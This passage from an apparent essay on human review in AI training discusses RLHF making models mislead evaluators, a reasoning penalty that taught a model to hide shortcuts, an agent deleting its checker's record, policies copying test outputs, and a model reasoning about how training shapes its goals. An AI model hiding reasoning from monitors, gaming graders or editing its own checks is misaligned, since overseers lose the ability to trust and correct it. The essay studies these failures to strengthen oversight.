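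The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. In one of the question-answering conditions, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. But they had not been much better than chance before training, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens properly.

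Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found major bugs in the study's training that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still consider it clear that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in practice.

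The evaluators did approve more of the wrong answers, so the study still shows that people can fail in this way without noticing. But the policy learned its behaviour in a faulty set-up, so a company shouldn't use the percentages in the table to predict the results of its own training. Other evidence supports the general point but doesn't provide a better estimate. For instance, Pu and colleagues cite an experiment with self-improving systems in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness fell.

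### Penalising what the reviewer reads

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

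Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The 61% measures how often words about shortcuts appeared. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was less reliable than before but still useful.

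In a comparable run without the penalty, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, although this was one small run and not part of any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI had found much the same in 2025, according to the Japanese explainer *AIの「考え中」の文* (科学なるほど新聞, 2026). An automatic monitor that was shown only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, and one that was also shown the reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised a model's reasoning on a different task, cheating became less common but continued, and the model stopped mentioning it. Written reasoning can leave things out even without a penalty. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its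 answer.

A company should therefore show reviewers the reasoning but keep it out of the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, similarly advise developers to consider how their decisions affect whether people can still learn anything from the reasoning. The company should take the same care with logs, warnings and any other evidence reviewers see. In one experiment, an agent that could edit itself removed the record that its checker relied on.

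### Passing by repetition

A flawed policy can also get through review without learning anything from it. Suppose reviewers miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. Whenever they reject a run, the engineers repeat it with different random numbers and submit the result, with the flaw intact. The chance that at least one of five submissions passes is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The company kept submitting candidates until a reviewer approved one. No reward was involved, and the fifth candidate may be no more convincing than the first. To keep the risk of approving a flawed candidate across five submissions down to 5%, reviewers could miss the flaw only about 1% of the time in each review.

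This calculation assumes that the five reviews are independent, meaning that a miss in one makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. That is reasonable if reviewers miss the flaw through passing lapses of attention. It is less reasonable if some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the flawed runs have an obvious flaw and half a subtle one, and each run keeps its own flaw when the engineers repeat it:

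| Flaw | Missed in one review | Passes at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 6% | 27% |
| Subtle | 54% | 98% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 62% |

The overall risk falls from 83% to 62%, but most of what remains comes from subtle flaws. Even after one review of 100 flawed candidates, 50 of each kind, 27 of the 30 that pass have the subtle flaw. If the company continues training from the candidates that pass, its later versions will mostly inherit flaws that its reviewers are bad at seeing. Keeping the verdicts out of the reward does not prevent this, because the verdicts still determine which candidates are trained further.

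A reviewer who knows about the earlier rejection knows what to look for, and so should miss the flaw less often. If the first reviewer misses it 30% of the time and each later one misses it only 5% of the time, the chance that it gets through in five submissions is 43%. Writing an automatic test for the flaw after the first rejection would be better still, if one is possible. The company should at least number the submissions and require the engineers to write down what they changed. The reviewer can then see when they only reran the training, and can refuse to review the policy until somebody has tried to fix the flaw.

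### Should human feedback stay out of training?

Some people may conclude from all this that human verdicts should never influence training. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Reviewers make some consistent mistakes.
2. Training on their verdicts rewards a policy for exploiting those mistakes.
3. The same reviewers can't see the result, because they would have to notice what they consistently miss.
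4. A company therefore loses its means of detecting a problem at the same time as it makes the problem worse.

This is a strong argument against relying on the reviewers who supply the reward to judge whether the training worked, but a weaker one for a complete ban. Many goals, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence, have no program that can check them, so people have to say what counts as good. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* also presented feedback during training as a safety measure, because a person can spot and correct unwanted behaviour as it develops. The robot hand shows that the person won't always spot it, but the designers did correct the problem once they noticed it.

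The more basic objection is that a company has to do something about a fault it finds, and any response lets the reviewer's verdict influence the policy it ends up with. Penalising the fault brings the verdict into training directly, and rewriting the reward or the tasks does so indirectly. If the company discards the run and starts another, it is selecting runs by what reviewers can see. It can prevent this influence only by ignoring the verdict, which would make the review pointless.

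So a company can't separate review from training completely, but it can control how much information passes between them. Over the 50-round run, the reviewer's marks could supply 6,000 verdicts for training a judge, which would then apply what it learned to millions of attempts. Four release decisions supply only four yes-or-no answers. These can still favour a hidden flaw, as happened with the repeated submissions, but they give the policy far less to fit. It seems sensible to allow human feedback in training where nothing else can define the goal, and to reserve a different review for checking whether the training worked.

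### Keeping a final review separate

In the 50-round example, one reviewer could label attempts for the judge while another, who has no part in training, reviews the four versions proposed for release. The second reviewer's marks would never become rewards or labels. When she rejects a version, she would tell the engineers what kind of fault she found but not show them the particular attempts, because they might fix the fault only in those cases. She would then test the repaired version on new attempts.

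Even if the final reviewer takes no part in training, engineers who adjust the run after every rejection will gradually fit it to her judgement, much as agents come to fit a benchmark that is repeatedly used to select them. A final review is most informative the first time, so engineers should use their own tests to find ordinary faults before they submit anything.

Bringing in fresh reviewers has a similar purpose. They have no stake in an earlier approval and may not share the previous reviewer's habits. But in the 2024 study, the people who judged the answers to questions had not supplied the ratings that trained the reward model, and they still approved more wrong answers after training. Given the bugs, this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a new reviewer with the same screen and the same two minutes will probably have many of the same blind spots. A reviewer with a different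 speciality, better tools or a whole afternoon is more promising.

The final review also has to show how the policy normally behaves. *Why do models task game*, an investigation of why models cut corners to get credit for a task, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how training might reinforce what it was doing. In their examples it seemed to be protecting goals its developer would approve of, and they noticed the pattern while reading transcripts, so it may be rare. The final reviewer should still read attempts at ordinary work as well as answers to obvious tests.

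### Checking what happened later

A review takes minutes, but some mistakes appear only later. A program may pass every test today and fail next month when somebody gives it an unusual file. If the company records which programs reviewers approved and later checks whether they worked, it can measure *f* directly. In the earlier calculation, the approval rate rose from 72% to 80% while the share of correct programs stayed at 60%. Someone who saw only the approval rate would think the policy was writing better programs, when it had only become more convincing.

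This measurement is practical if thorough tests can establish which programs work. Suppose the company takes 250 programs from an early version and 250 from a late one. If 60% of each set are correct, each contains about 100 wrong programs, enough to tell a 30% miss rate from a 50% one. At two minutes a program, reviewing both sets takes about 17 hours, or roughly one day of the company's review time. The reviewers should see the two sets mixed together, without knowing which version wrote each program.

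Planted faults can't replace this check. They test whether reviewers catch the faults that engineers thought to plant, while training may reinforce faults that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues found this problem with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did hardly better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

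Outcomes can also supply the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A company with a reliable slow check should use it in training wherever it can, provided it keeps some of the checks for evaluation only. But the self-play run lasts twelve and a half days, so a fault that takes a month to appear can help only with the next run. Some outcomes never become clear, such as whether different advice would have served a user better.

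### Repairing the cause

When a reviewer finds a fault, the quickest repair is usually to penalise whatever she saw. This can teach the policy to hide the fault, as Google's penalty on written reasoning did. A better repair removes the reason the fault earned reward. The Road Runner policy kept getting past its classifier because dying still earned it points, and more labels didn't change that.

The company faces a similar choice with the round-24 candidate. If the extra test confirms that the policy has been copying expected outputs from the test file, the company could subtract points whenever the screener flags an attempt for copying. The policy would then score higher by not copying, but also by copying in ways the screener misses. Alternatively, the company could move the tests to a machine the policy can't reach. The policy could then no longer copy the outputs, so the screener's mistakes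 wouldn't matter for this fault.

Finding the cause is often harder than it was here. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that engineers can change the pressure responsible instead of guessing from the behaviour. Apollo and its collaborators have tested the method in several training systems, but a company would still have to define the trait and recognise it when it occurs, so the problem of traits that reviewers can't see remains.

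The company should judge any repair by a measure that the repair did not use. If it has penalised flagged attempts, the number of flags would fall whether the policy had stopped copying or had only stopped getting caught. The company could instead compare the old and new versions on tasks whose tests neither has ever been able to read. A policy that has learned to solve the tasks should score higher there than the old version. If the flags have nearly disappeared but the score has not changed, the company has probably trained the policy to pass review.
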